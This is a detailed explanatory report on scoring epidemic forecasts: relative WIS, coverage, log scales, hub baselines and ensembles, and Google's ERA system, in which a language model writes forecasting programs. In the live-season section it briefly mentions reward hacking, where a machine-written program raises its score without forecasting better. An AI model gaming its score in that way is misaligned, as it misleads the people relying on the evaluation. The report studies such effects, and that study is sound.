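
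Skipping difficult weeks lowers a team's average WIS. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* describes this bias in COVID-19 forecasts, where scores tend to be lower when few people are ill, and corrects it by comparing forecasters only on shared forecast dates. Relative WIS applies the same correction across a whole hub.

Suppose a hub has a baseline and two models, and that model Y skips the busy week.

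| | WIS, quiet week | WIS, busy week | Average WIS | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 100 | 55 | 1.0 |
| Model X | 8 | 80 | 44 | 0.8 |
| Model Y | 12 | skipped | 12 | 1.2 |

Y has by far the best average WIS of the three models, although it did worst in the only week it forecast. To calculate its relative WIS, evaluators first divide its average WIS by each model's, using only the forecasts that both made. Y's ratio is 12/10 = 1.2 against the baseline, 12/8 = 1.5 against X, and 1 against itself.

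They then take the geometric mean of these n ratios, which is the nth root of their product. For Y it is the cube root of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1, or about 1.22. A geometric mean suits ratios because being twice as bad as one rival and half as bad as another averages out to 1.

Finally, they divide each model's geometric mean by the baseline's. The baseline's ratios are 55/44 against X, 10/12 against Y and 1 against itself, so its geometric mean is about 1.01. Y's relative WIS is therefore 1.22/1.01, or about 1.2, which means about 20% more error than the baseline.

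A "same as last week" baseline does well when an epidemic is flat, as in Germany in 2020, and badly when it is growing quickly. Dividing Y's score by the baseline's on the weeks they share, and ignoring X, would therefore make Y look good if it forecast only during rapid growth. Including the scores of other models, such as X, partly corrects for this.

The adjustment can change whether a model scores better than the baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that in 2022–23 the UNC_IDD-InfluPaint model had an average WIS of 61.14, better than the baseline's 67.69. But it submitted only 76% of the forecasts, and its relative WIS was 1.05, slightly worse than the baseline. The VTSanghani-ExogModel submitted 80% of the forecasts. Its average WIS of 72.30 was worse than the baseline's, but its relative WIS of 0.98 was slightly better.

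Relative WIS does not measure how a model would have done in the weeks it skipped, so it does not fully remove the advantage of skipping. It also needs enough overlap between the models' forecasts, and Bosse, Gruson and colleagues advise comparing only models that submitted at least half of the forecasts. Tournaments on world events often handle uneven participation with peer scores, which compare forecasters who answered the same question.

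Readers also need to check how a relative WIS is defined, because papers differ. *EpiFlow* uses a baseline of ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past values. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* divides by the score of FluSight's median ensemble, which is much harder to beat than a forecast that repeats last week's value. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, on COVID-19 in England, uses the geometric mean itself without the final division by a baseline, so a value of 1 means roughly an average model. A company could truthfully report a relative WIS of 0.95 under any of these definitions.

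The preferred form of this comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) is a skill score, the percentage improvement over a benchmark. A score 0.79 times the benchmark's is a 21% improvement. The paper excludes the logarithmic score, which can be negative when the forecast is a continuous distribution, so a percentage based on the ratio of two averages may have no useful meaning.

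### Calibration and coverage

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability should happen. For intervals, evaluators measure coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside. If a forecaster's 95% intervals cover fewer than 95% of outcomes, the forecaster is overconfident, and if they cover more, the intervals are too wide.

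A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Suppose it rains on 60 of 200 days. One forecaster says 30% every day. Another says 90% on 50 days, 45 of which are rainy, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second 0.09. The second forecaster is sharper, meaning that the forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%. Sharpness is useful only if the forecasts are also calibrated, because a forecaster can say 99% every day without knowing anything about the weather.

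The same gap between calibration and accuracy appears in real forecasts. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts of weekly deaths in US states from April 2020 to October 2021.

| Model | Outcomes inside the 50% interval | Outcomes inside the 95% interval | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
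| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 3.17 |
| IHME-SEIR | 25% | 59% | 0.79 |

The epiforecasts model had nearly the same coverage as the baseline but more than three times the error. Coverage doesn't depend on how wide an interval is, and a miss by one death counts the same as a miss by a thousand. The IHME model's intervals were much too narrow, but its forecasts were close enough to the outcomes to beat the baseline by 21% on relative WIS. A hospital that relied on that score alone and planned around the 95% interval would still be misled, because the outcome fell outside the interval 41% of the time. Evaluators therefore report coverage alongside a proper score.

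A model with better coverage can still have a worse score. Bracher, Ray and colleagues compare one-week-ahead forecasts from two models, SARIMA and KCDE, in the 2016–17 flu season. SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes, fairly close to the target, while KCDE's covered all of them. But KCDE had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The two models' intervals were similar in width, so KCDE scored better because its intervals were better placed.

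Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in the weeks that matter most. In 2022–23, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals for one week ahead covered 86% of outcomes over the season, but only 29% in the worst week, when flu was rising quickly. A model can average exactly 95% coverage with intervals that are too wide in quiet months and too narrow in a surge.

### Scoring on a log scale

The WIS measures errors in numbers of people, so large states and peak weeks dominate the average. Taking the natural logarithm of every quantile and every outcome before computing the WIS turns absolute errors into relative ones. This log-transformed WIS is unrelated to the logarithmic score.

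On the ordinary scale, a forecast of 200 deaths when 400 occur is off by 200, and a forecast of 2 when 4 occur is off by 2. On the log scale, both errors are ln 2, or about 0.69. Bracher, Ray and colleagues use almost this example to defend the ordinary scale, arguing that the first error matters more and should be penalized more.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue that evaluators should use the log scale as well as the ordinary scale, because epidemics grow by multiplication. If cases rise exponentially, the error on the log scale is the error in the predicted growth rate multiplied by the forecast horizon. The log scale also treats overprediction and underprediction by the same factor alike. If 100 cases occur, forecasts of 50 and 200 have log errors of the same size, but their ordinary errors are 50 and 100. Bosse,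 Abbott and colleagues compared the two scales using forecasts from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. On the ordinary scale, the largest penalties came from predicting further increases after a peak had passed, while the penalty for missing the start of a new wave was small because case counts were still low. The log scale penalized missing the start of a wave much more heavily.

Both arguments are sound, but for different uses. A national agency that allocates beds should care about the number of patients, while an agency that wants warning of a new wave should care about growth. The choice can determine whether a model beats the baseline, as it did for three of these four models in FluSight's 2022–23 season.

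| Model | Relative WIS, ordinary scale | Relative WIS, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| CEPH-Rtrend_fluH | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| UNC_IDD-InfluPaint | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.88 | 0.82 |

The Johns Hopkins model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, had 88% more error than the baseline on the natural scale but 18% less on the log scale. The most likely reason is that some of its forecasts were far too high, which the log scale penalizes much less. If its team could choose the scale after the season, they could present the worst of the 18 models evaluated as better than the baseline.

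The choice of scale affects strong models less. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* found no notable overall difference in performance, and the same five models led on both scales in each season. In the European data, the hub's ensemble ranked first on both scales, while other models changed rank.

Evaluators who score forecasts on the log scale usually add 1 to every count first, because zero has no logarithm. This hardly affects counts in the hundreds, but it reduces the error for a forecast of 2 and an outcome of 4 from 0.69 to 0.51. Evaluators also have to take logarithms before scoring. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues simulated scoring first and then taking the logarithm of each score. The resulting score was no longer proper and rewarded overconfidence: when the true spread of the outcomes was 1, a forecaster got the best average score by reporting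 a spread of 0.9.

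## Baselines and ensembles in disease forecasting hubs

Hubs compare every model with a baseline, to see whether it improves on last week's number, and with an ensemble, to see whether it improves on the other teams' combined forecasts. Many models don't beat the baseline, and very few beat the ensemble.

### The "no change" baseline

A "no change" forecast needs intervals as well as a median, because the weighted interval score (WIS) measures both. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub built one. The median for every future week is the state's latest weekly count. For the spread, the hub lists all of the state's past week-to-week changes, adds the same changes with the opposite sign, and takes the quantiles of the combined list. Using both signs makes a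 rise and a fall equally likely. For later weeks, the hub repeats the one-week step, which widens the intervals. It replaces any negative quantile with zero.

Suppose a state's last six weekly counts were 90, 100, 94, 110, 102 and 105. The changes were +10, −6, +16, −8 and +3, so the combined list of changes and their negatives runs from −16 to +16. Its 10% and 90% quantiles are about −11 and +11. The baseline for next week therefore has a median of 105 and an 80% interval from 94 to 116.

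This forecast is hard to beat one week ahead because an epidemic usually changes little in a week. If admissions stand at 1,000 and grow by 10% a week, the baseline will be 100 too low after one week and 464 too low after four. Chance and late reporting might shift any week's count by 100, so a model with exactly the right growth rate gains little over the baseline at one week but much more at four. In the US hub's forecasts of COVID-19 deaths, Cramer and colleagues found that 11 models had a better average WIS than the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did four weeks ahead. The best model's error was 30% lower than the baseline's at one week and 43% lower at four.

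As the German and Polish study showed for cases, a longer horizon helps only if the model gets the trend right. A model that extends a rise beyond the peak can do much worse than one that predicts no change.

The baseline's wide intervals also help it. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) found in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* that the baseline beat most teams while cases were rising or falling. Its flat forecast was bound to be wrong in those periods, but it still scored better because the teams' intervals were too narrow. In quiet periods, its wide intervals worsened its score. The baseline also carries errors in the data into its forecasts. If a state adds a backlog of old deaths to one week, the baseline predicts the inflated number for each of the next four weeks. This seems to matter little on average, since CEID-Walk, a similar model with a simple correction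 for outliers, had a relative WIS of 1.00 on deaths, the same as the baseline.

### How hubs build an ensemble

Like the German and Polish study, the US hub combined forecasts by taking the mean or the median of the teams' numbers at each quantile. One extreme forecast can badly distort the mean. If three teams predict 100, 110 and 5,000 deaths, the mean is 1,737 and the median is 110. In February 2021, Ohio's reported deaths showed a large spike, which the data providers later spread over earlier weeks. Ray and colleagues show forecasts from the week of the spike that differ by orders of magnitude. The US hub had already switched from the mean to the median in July 2020, and the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub did so a year later, according to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*.

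These ensembles are untrained, meaning that every model counts equally. A trained ensemble gives more weight to models that have done well recently. Ray and colleagues set each model's weight with the formula

w = exp(−θ × r) / Σ exp(−θ × r),

where r is the model's relative WIS over recent weeks and the sum covers all the models. If θ is 0, all weights are equal. If θ is 5, three models with relative WIS of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 get weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. Each week, the program picks the θ that would have given the ensemble the best WIS over the recent past.

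Combining quantiles can hide disagreement between models. Suppose one model gives a 95% interval of 95–105 admissions and another gives 195–205. Averaging the ends produces an interval of 145–155, to which both models give very little probability. Averaging the probabilities instead would put half the chance near 100 and half near 200. Ray and colleagues found that their median ensemble's intervals tended to rank near the middle of the models' intervals in width, so if most models are overconfident, the ensemble probably will be too.

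### Why combining forecasts helps

Suppose two forecasters predict 120 and 90 hospital admissions, and 100 people are admitted. The forecasters miss by 15 on average, but the mean of their forecasts is 105, which misses by only 5. If they had predicted 120 and 110, the mean would be 115 and would miss by 15, the same as their average miss. Averaging helps when the forecasts fall on opposite sides of the outcome, and the mean never misses by more than the forecasters do on average. Likewise, if the hub averages the forecasts at each quantile level, the ensemble's weighted interval score is never worse than its members' average score. A median ensemble can do worse than that average, and either kind of ensemble can do worse than its best member.

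The size of the gain depends on how closely the errors move together. If N models are unbiased and equally accurate, and every pair of models has an error correlation of ρ, the typical error of their mean is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

times the typical error of one model.

| Models averaged | Typical error, independent errors (ρ = 0) | Typical error, correlated errors (ρ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
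| 2 | 71% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 84% |
| 28 | 19% | 78% |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured an average correlation of about 0.60 among a subset of the US hub's models of COVID-19 cases. When they sorted the models into three groups, the average within groups was 0.82. They attribute this to teams using similar methods and the same few data sources. On deaths, the hub's ensemble had 24% less absolute error than the median model. This is close to the 22% in the last row of the table, although the correlation was measured on cases. The ensemble beat the best single model by only about 1%.

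Dudley and Eisenberg overstate what the hub lost. They calculate that 28 weak but independent models, each with 95% of the baseline's error, would form an ensemble with 3% of the baseline's error. They divide the error by 28, but averaging divides only the variance by 28. The typical error is divided by the square root of 28, which leaves about 18% of the baseline's error and would still be far better than anything a hub has achieved.

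The table also suggests that a hub needs few models. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* tested this by building ensembles from many combinations of models that forecast COVID-19 in Europe. Performance usually improved most between two and four models, and it varied less between combinations as the ensembles grew. But the paper found no clear benefit from diversity, either from mixing types of model or from choosing models whose forecasts were further apart. The samples of single-type ensembles were small, so this doesn't refute the mathematical argument for diversity, but the case for recruiting unusual models still depends mostly on that argument.

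### COVID-19 deaths in the United States

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models for forecasting weekly deaths, including the hub's own baseline and ensemble, using more than 550,000 predictions. The forecasts were for one to four weeks ahead and were submitted over 79 weeks.

The ensemble had the best relative WIS, 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. Eighteen models, including the ensemble, beat the baseline, and nine did not. Three of the 18 beat it narrowly, scoring 0.98 or 0.99. The best individual models were close behind the ensemble. UMass-MechBayes, from the University of Massachusetts, scored 0.63, and Karlen-pypm, by Dean Karlen of the University of Victoria's physics department, scored 0.64.

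The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model. A median lies in the middle of the submissions, so some team is usually closer to the outcome. But the closest team kept changing, and even the weakest models were sometimes the best for a particular state and week. The ensemble was the only model that ranked in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts, and the only one that beat the baseline in every location. It was also the only one with roughly the right coverage at both levels, with 53% of outcomes inside its 50% intervals and 90% inside its 95% intervals. This consistency matters to a health department, which has to choose a forecast before it knows which model will be most accurate that week.

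### Companies, individuals and extra data

Most entrants came from universities, but consultancies, contractors and private individuals also took part. The table shows their results on COVID-19 deaths and flu hospital admissions. The flu results come from *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

| Entry | Entered by | Forecasts | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
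| OliverWyman-Navigator | Oliver Wyman, a consultancy | COVID-19 deaths | 0.72 |
| SteveMcConnell-CovidComplete | An individual | COVID-19 deaths | 0.74 |
| BPagano-RtDriven | An individual | COVID-19 deaths | 0.77 |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | An individual | COVID-19 deaths | 1.13 |
| PSI-DRAFT | Predictive Science Inc | COVID-19 deaths | 1.51 |
| PSI-DICE | Predictive Science Inc | Flu, 2021–22 and 2022–23 | 0.83, then 0.70 |
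| SigSci-TSENS | Signature Science | Flu, 2021–22 and 2022–23 | 1.03, then 1.00 |
| SigSci-CREG | Signature Science | Flu, 2021–22 and 2022–23 | 1.97, then 1.33 |
| IEM_Health-FluProject | IEM | Flu, 2021–22 | 1.05 |
| GH-Flusight | Guidehouse, a consultancy | Flu, 2021–22 | 1.81 |

University models' scores ranged just as widely, from 0.63 to 3.17 for deaths. A large consultancy did about as well as one man working alone, and neither matched the ensemble. A company's success with one disease is also a poor guide to its results with another. Predictive Science came third in both flu seasons, but its model of COVID-19 deaths was among the worst. That model was one of the few that did not use case counts, which probably explains part of its poor score.

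Researchers from Google Cloud and Microsoft helped write the deaths study, but neither company has a model among the 28. The results also predate the models Google entered in 2025–26.

Companies often advertise unusual data as their advantage. Of the seven best single models of COVID-19 deaths, four used data beyond counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, such as data on people's movements. About half of all the single models that beat the baseline did too. The extra data was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good score, but this comparison can't show whether it helped, because the models differed in many other ways. A company can find out whether the data helps its own product by running the same model with and without it.

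### COVID-19 cases

Forecasts of cases would be more useful than forecasts of deaths, because people test positive weeks before they die. But cases are much harder to forecast, because they have no early signal as reliable as case counts are for deaths.

Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts submitted to the US hub from July 2020 to December 2021. At state level, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline, and one of the seven was the hub's ensemble. Nationally, 11 did. Results were generally worse for smaller places, although local forecasts are the ones a county health department needs most.

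Nearly all the teams were overconfident. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level, and one model's 95% intervals contained as few as 23%. In November 2020, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories, even for forecasts one week ahead. After similar failures in later surges, the CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, at the start of the Omicron wave, the counts for most places fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval at every horizon.

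Microsoft's model, DeepSTIA, was one of only six that beat the baseline both nationally and at state level. The strongest entry, LNQ-ens1, combined three machine-learning models and outperformed the hub's ensemble on most measures. The LNQ team stopped submitting in June 2021, so its record doesn't cover the Delta and Omicron waves. Because the team chose the three models' weights by hand each week, the result is better evidence of how well people forecast with machine learning than of how well an AI system forecasts alone.

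### Flu and the European hub

Flu forecasters have more history to learn from, but many of their models also do worse than the baseline. Six of 23 models beat it in FluSight's 2021–22 season, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models improved, because the baseline predicts no change and the second season had a steep early surge. FluSight's ensemble came second in the first season and fifth in the second. According to the *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, only Carnegie Mellon's CMU-TimeSeries beat the ensemble in both seasons.

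Hines and colleagues found that no type of model consistently performed best over ten seasons. When the target was flu-like illness, statistical models, which learn patterns from past data, generally did better than mechanistic models, which simulate how infection spreads, and machine learning models. That advantage disappeared when the target changed to hospital admissions. A label such as "AI-powered" is therefore little help in judging how well a flu model will do.

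Individual teams have performed more consistently than model types. *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health* reports that one team had the best score in four consecutive flu seasons, from 2014–15 to 2017–18. Hines and colleagues found that teams with more years in FluSight tended to forecast more accurately, and the relationship was statistically significant in four seasons. Teams may improve with practice, but the pattern may also arise because weak teams drop out. In the European COVID-19 data, models that forecast deaths were slightly more likely to be missing the next week if they had scored badly.

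ECDC launched RespiCast, a European hub for respiratory diseases, in 2023. The number of participating models grew from 15 to 25 from one season to the next, according to Vaccines Today's *Disease forecasting*. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25 in 26 countries. The models forecast rates of flu-like illness and acute respiratory infection up to four weeks ahead. The ensemble beat both the baseline and the individual models in most countries and rounds. Its prediction intervals were fairly reliable but tended to be too narrow, especially in certain countries. The ensemble did relatively worse in some weeks, and the paper suggests this was partly because fewer teams took part.

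### Should better models count for more?

Giving more weight to better models, instead of taking a plain median, worked at first for flu. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza...* describes an ensemble of 21 forecasting systems, weighted by their accuracy in past seasons. The CDC adopted this ensemble as its main approach for 2018–19.

Trained ensembles had mixed results for COVID-19. During development, which ran until the end of April 2021, Ray and colleagues' trained ensembles beat the untrained versions for both cases and deaths. The researchers then held the method fixed, using the ten best recent models and a 12-week training period, and evaluated it until March 2022. The trained ensembles still did better on deaths but did worse on cases. In Europe they did worse than the untrained median on both, possibly because many models covered only a few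 countries, leaving few of the top ten available in the others.

In July 2021, during the Delta wave, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the US hub to predict rapid growth in cases, and it had by far the best score. The trained ensemble therefore gave it more weight. But the model kept predicting growth as the wave began to recede, and within weeks it had the worst score of all, which hurt the ensemble's case forecasts. Something similar happened in the Omicron wave with JHUAPL-Bucky, a model from Johns Hopkins. In January 2022, the hub capped each model's weight in its trained ensembles at 30%, after a back-test showed that a cap would have greatly improved the case forecasts.

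*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* repeated the comparison for flu admissions from 2022 to 2025. In every season, at least one trained ensemble beat FluSight's untrained median, but the best trained ensemble changed from season to season. The table shows two of the six trained ensembles, named by the length of their training period. The scores are for national forecasts, and a score below 1 is better than the untrained median.

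| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |

After two seasons, an organiser would sensibly have chosen the six-week median, but in the third season it did worse than no training. The method that did best in the third season had done worse than the baseline in the first. Because the set of flu models now changes from year to year, organisers can't rely on a long record as they could in 2018. The untrained median remains FluSight's standard method, and in 2024–25 it had 44% less error than the baseline on national forecasts.

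### Turning points

The untrained median also handles sudden change poorly, because it barely moves when only one model in 30 predicts a surge. In the US hub, forecasts of deaths tended to be too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Cramer and colleagues examined several waves closely and found that the ensemble's 95% intervals covered fewer than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. The intervals covered at least 95% in Louisiana and Michigan, but only because they were very wide.

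The ensemble's advantage over other models can disappear at such times. Its worst week for forecasting deaths four weeks ahead came in early December 2020, during the winter surge, and 15 of the 26 other models did better that week. In the worst week of the 2022–23 season, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals for four weeks ahead covered only 15% of outcomes.

A company could build a persuasive advertisement from weeks like these. In July 2021, the team behind Karlen-pypm could truthfully have said that no other model in the hub had foreseen the Delta surge in cases. The advertisement would not have shown the same model's poor forecasts a few weeks later. Scoring only the turning points can mislead even an independent evaluator, because it rewards constant alarms. A company that claims its model is better at turning points should define them before the season and also report the model's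 score for all other weeks.

### Is the ensemble a fair rival?

A company whose model loses to an ensemble may object that the comparison is unfair, because the ensemble pools the work of dozens of teams. This objection is valid if the question is which modelling method is best, and single models should then be compared with each other. A model that loses to the ensemble may still improve it if its errors differ from those of the other models. Dudley and Eisenberg suggest that hubs publish each model's contribution to the ensemble alongside its score.

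A health department deciding whether to buy a forecast needs to know whether it is more accurate than the ensemble the department can already use for free. The CDC, for example, publishes its flu ensemble on its website, where anyone can download the data. For COVID-19 deaths, a product with a relative WIS of 0.75 could truthfully claim 25% less error than the baseline. But a department that used it instead of the ensemble, which scored 0.61, would have increased its error by 23%.

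Beating an ensemble is difficult but possible. Four models did so in FluSight's 2022–23 season, and one of them, MIGHTE-Nsemble, was also an ensemble. A company can likewise combine several models or add its own forecasts to the public ones, but it then needs to show that the result is better than the public forecasts alone.

For a fair comparison, the company also has to make its forecasts by the hub's deadline. Many buyers want forecasts of something that no hub covers, such as admissions to a single hospital. They can still compare the product with a "no change" forecast and a simple statistical model. For world events, a market price can sometimes replace the ensemble as a benchmark.

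## AI models for disease and weather under live test

In September 2025, researchers at Google reported that, in a back-test, programs written by a language model forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the US hub's ensemble. The following winter, Google submitted weekly forecasts from a revised version of the system to the hubs, so the back-tested claim can be compared with a live record.

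### How the system writes a forecasting program

Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, call the system Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). ERA does not ask the language model for a forecast. The language model writes a program that makes the forecasts, and ERA runs the program on past data and computes its weighted interval score (WIS). It then repeats these steps:

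1. ERA picks one of the programs written so far.
2. The language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments) receives that program and its score, and writes a new version.
3. ERA runs and scores the new version.
4. ERA adds the new version to a tree, as a branch of the program it came from.

If ERA always picked the best program, it could spend the whole search polishing one mediocre idea. It therefore picks the program with the highest value of

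rank score + c × (1/n) × √N / (1 + V).

The rank score depends on the program's rank among the n programs so far. V is 1 plus the number of programs descended from it, N is the sum of V over all programs, and c is a constant set to 1. For example, if rank scores run from 0 to 1, the tree has 100 programs and N is 400, then the best program, with a rank score of 1 and 18 descendants, has a total of 1.01. A program with a rank score of 0.95 and no descendants has a total of 1.05, so ERA works on that one next.

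Scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs. Researchers can add ideas to the prompt, such as a summary of a published method or a suggestion to combine two methods.

The tree search seems to help. On a flu task, Aygün and colleagues compared it with taking the best of many separate attempts by the same language model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search reached a WIS of 72.70, against 92.39 for separate attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.47, within the normal variation between runs. These scores come from the same weeks the search was optimized on, so they don't show how accurate the programs would be on new data.

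### The back-test on COVID-19

For each forecasting period in the 2024–25 season, ERA ran a new search for the program that did best over the preceding six weeks, then used that program to forecast the period. This kept ERA from choosing a program by its performance on the weeks to be forecast. The forecasts covered 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three, in the hub's 23 quantiles. Their average WIS was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

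Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 machine-written models beat the ensemble. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because it covers only three forecast dates and the 14 were the successes from a larger set. For example, ten of them came from 26 programs that each combined two existing methods.

The rolling window excluded future weeks but let in later corrections to past weeks. Aygün and colleagues used the data as it stood on May 1, 2025, instead of as it stood on each forecast date, so ERA's programs could start from corrected counts that the hub's teams did not have. The same advantage may partly explain why, when ERA rebuilt eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions, six of its versions outperformed the originals.

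In the week of the announcement, a researcher who had submitted forecasts to the hub during the pandemic published a blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025). The post called the result intriguing but warned that models that looked strong on past data had often failed in real time, partly because agencies correct their reports afterwards.

### How much of the gain came from corrected data

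In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) measured the effect using forecasts that Google's researchers provided on request. They sorted 1,430 state-week combinations by how much the last count available at the time was later revised. They then divided the average WIS of Google's forecasts by the ensemble's, so a value below 1 means Google's forecasts did better.

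| Later change in the last available count | Share of state-weeks | Google's WIS ÷ ensemble's WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All | 100% | 0.89 |

Google's forecasts and the hub's were equally accurate where later corrections barely changed the count. Google's advantage was largest where the hub's teams had worked from badly wrong numbers. The nine state-weeks with the largest corrections made up less than 1% of the test but accounted for 20% of Google's overall advantage. One forecast date during the Christmas holidays, when reporting is especially unreliable, accounted for 28%.

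Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually the entire gain, which is probably a little too strong. In the 61% of state-weeks where the count changed by 10% or less, Google's WIS was still 6% better. Weeks with large corrections may also be harder to forecast for other reasons, and Google's programs could have been better at forecasting them. However, when Bracher and Funk ranked corrections by number of admissions instead of by percentage, the advantage in the 61% of state-weeks with the smallest corrections was only 2%. Rerunning the search on data vintages would give a more exact answer. Either way, the back-test does not support the claimed 11% improvement, although matching the ensemble would itself be a good result for machine-written programs.

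### The live season

Google began submitting flu forecasts for every state when FluSight opened in November 2025, according to Google Research (2026), and joined the hubs for COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) late that year. The system, which had chosen a single program in the back-test, now combined several machine-written models into its own ensemble.

*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ensemble consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's hub ensembles for all three diseases. Google's announcement of the results, *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026), goes further and says that the ensemble's forecasts had the best season-average accuracy of any model for each disease. Bracher and Funk, who had rejected the back-test, find the live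 result convincing. Google's programs could not have used corrected data this time, because the corrections did not exist yet.

The season average doesn't show how the lead varied with the forecast horizon. A system could rank first by estimating the current week very well and still be ordinary at forecasting three weeks ahead, which gives hospitals more time to act.

Google Research's rankings, published in April, used the WIS on the log scale. Martinson and colleagues also had the system optimize log-scale scores. In retrospective experiments, they found that this prevented reward hacking, in which a program improves its score without doing the intended task better. It is legitimate to optimize a system for the score used to rank it, but the system could rank differently on the ordinary scale.

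Google's forecasts were probably part of the flu ensemble they were compared with, since the CDC listed Google's model, Google_SAI-FluEns, among the contributors in February 2026. This hardly matters for flu, because one entry has little effect on a median of about 37 entries. Any effect would make Google's lead look smaller, because a good entry improves the ensemble. The overlap could matter much more for RSV. In one week's round described in the CDC's *RSV Ensemble Forecasts*, only four groups had hospital forecasts eligible for the ensemble. An ensemble of four is also easier to beat than one of 37.

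The scoring of the flu and COVID-19 forecasts was not fully independent, because Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for both diseases, is also a co-author of Martinson and colleagues' paper and a consultant on the project, as Google Research disclosed. The risk of bias is limited, because outsiders can download the dated forecasts and score them again. RSV had no public leaderboard in April, and Google relied on its own analysis. Outsiders also can't confirm from the hub files that the system worked autonomously, so that part of the claim depends on the team's own account.

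Google's live result covers three diseases but only one winter, and a model's rank can change a lot between seasons. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that InfluPaint, a model from the University of North Carolina, ranked 24th of 27 FluSight models on average WIS in 2023–24 and first of 36 in 2024–25. The team had improved the model in between, so the rise was not all luck, but in 2024–25 it ranked only 11th on relative WIS. The thousands of forecasts in a season are also far from independent, since flu tends to rise and fall in many states at once. The FluSight ensemble, by contrast, has a ten-season record, which Hines and colleagues reviewed. Google's result is good evidence that machine-written models can compete with the best human teams, but it would take several more seasons to show that they are reliably better than the ensemble.

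### Pretrained models on flu

Other AI systems produce the forecast themselves. A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained on many series of numbers, often from unrelated fields such as traffic and finance, and then applied to a new series. Some researchers have also adapted language models to forecasting by converting the numbers into a form the models can process.

*Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (Jafari, Fox and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 neural models' forecasts of flu in ten US regions, one to four weeks ahead. The best was a "mixture of experts", which combines the outputs of several pretrained models. Pretraining helped most for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, and when the pretraining data resembled flu data. Methods based on language models did worse than those built for numerical data. This doesn't conflict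 with Google's result, because ERA uses its language model to write ordinary code, which then does the arithmetic.

The study was a back-test, although a more careful one than Google's. Jafari and colleagues say they used only the version of each series available on the forecast date. But the winning model was their own earlier design, and the comparison did not include FluSight's ensemble. They also scored only single-number forecasts, so the result doesn't show whether the models' intervals were too narrow. Pretraining could also have leaked information about the test period. One pretraining dataset, weekly COVID-19 deaths, runs to early 2025, as does the flu data. Unless the researchers cut off the deaths data before the test weeks, a model could have learned from it how respiratory illness or reporting behaved during the period it was supposed to predict.

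Even so, this test was much closer to what health agencies need than many earlier ones. A common machine learning benchmark uses a single national flu series and tests forecasts 24 to 60 weeks ahead, so success on it is poor evidence that a model can forecast next week in one region. Time-LLM, which feeds time series to a language model, had reported state-of-the-art results on a group of benchmarks that included this one.

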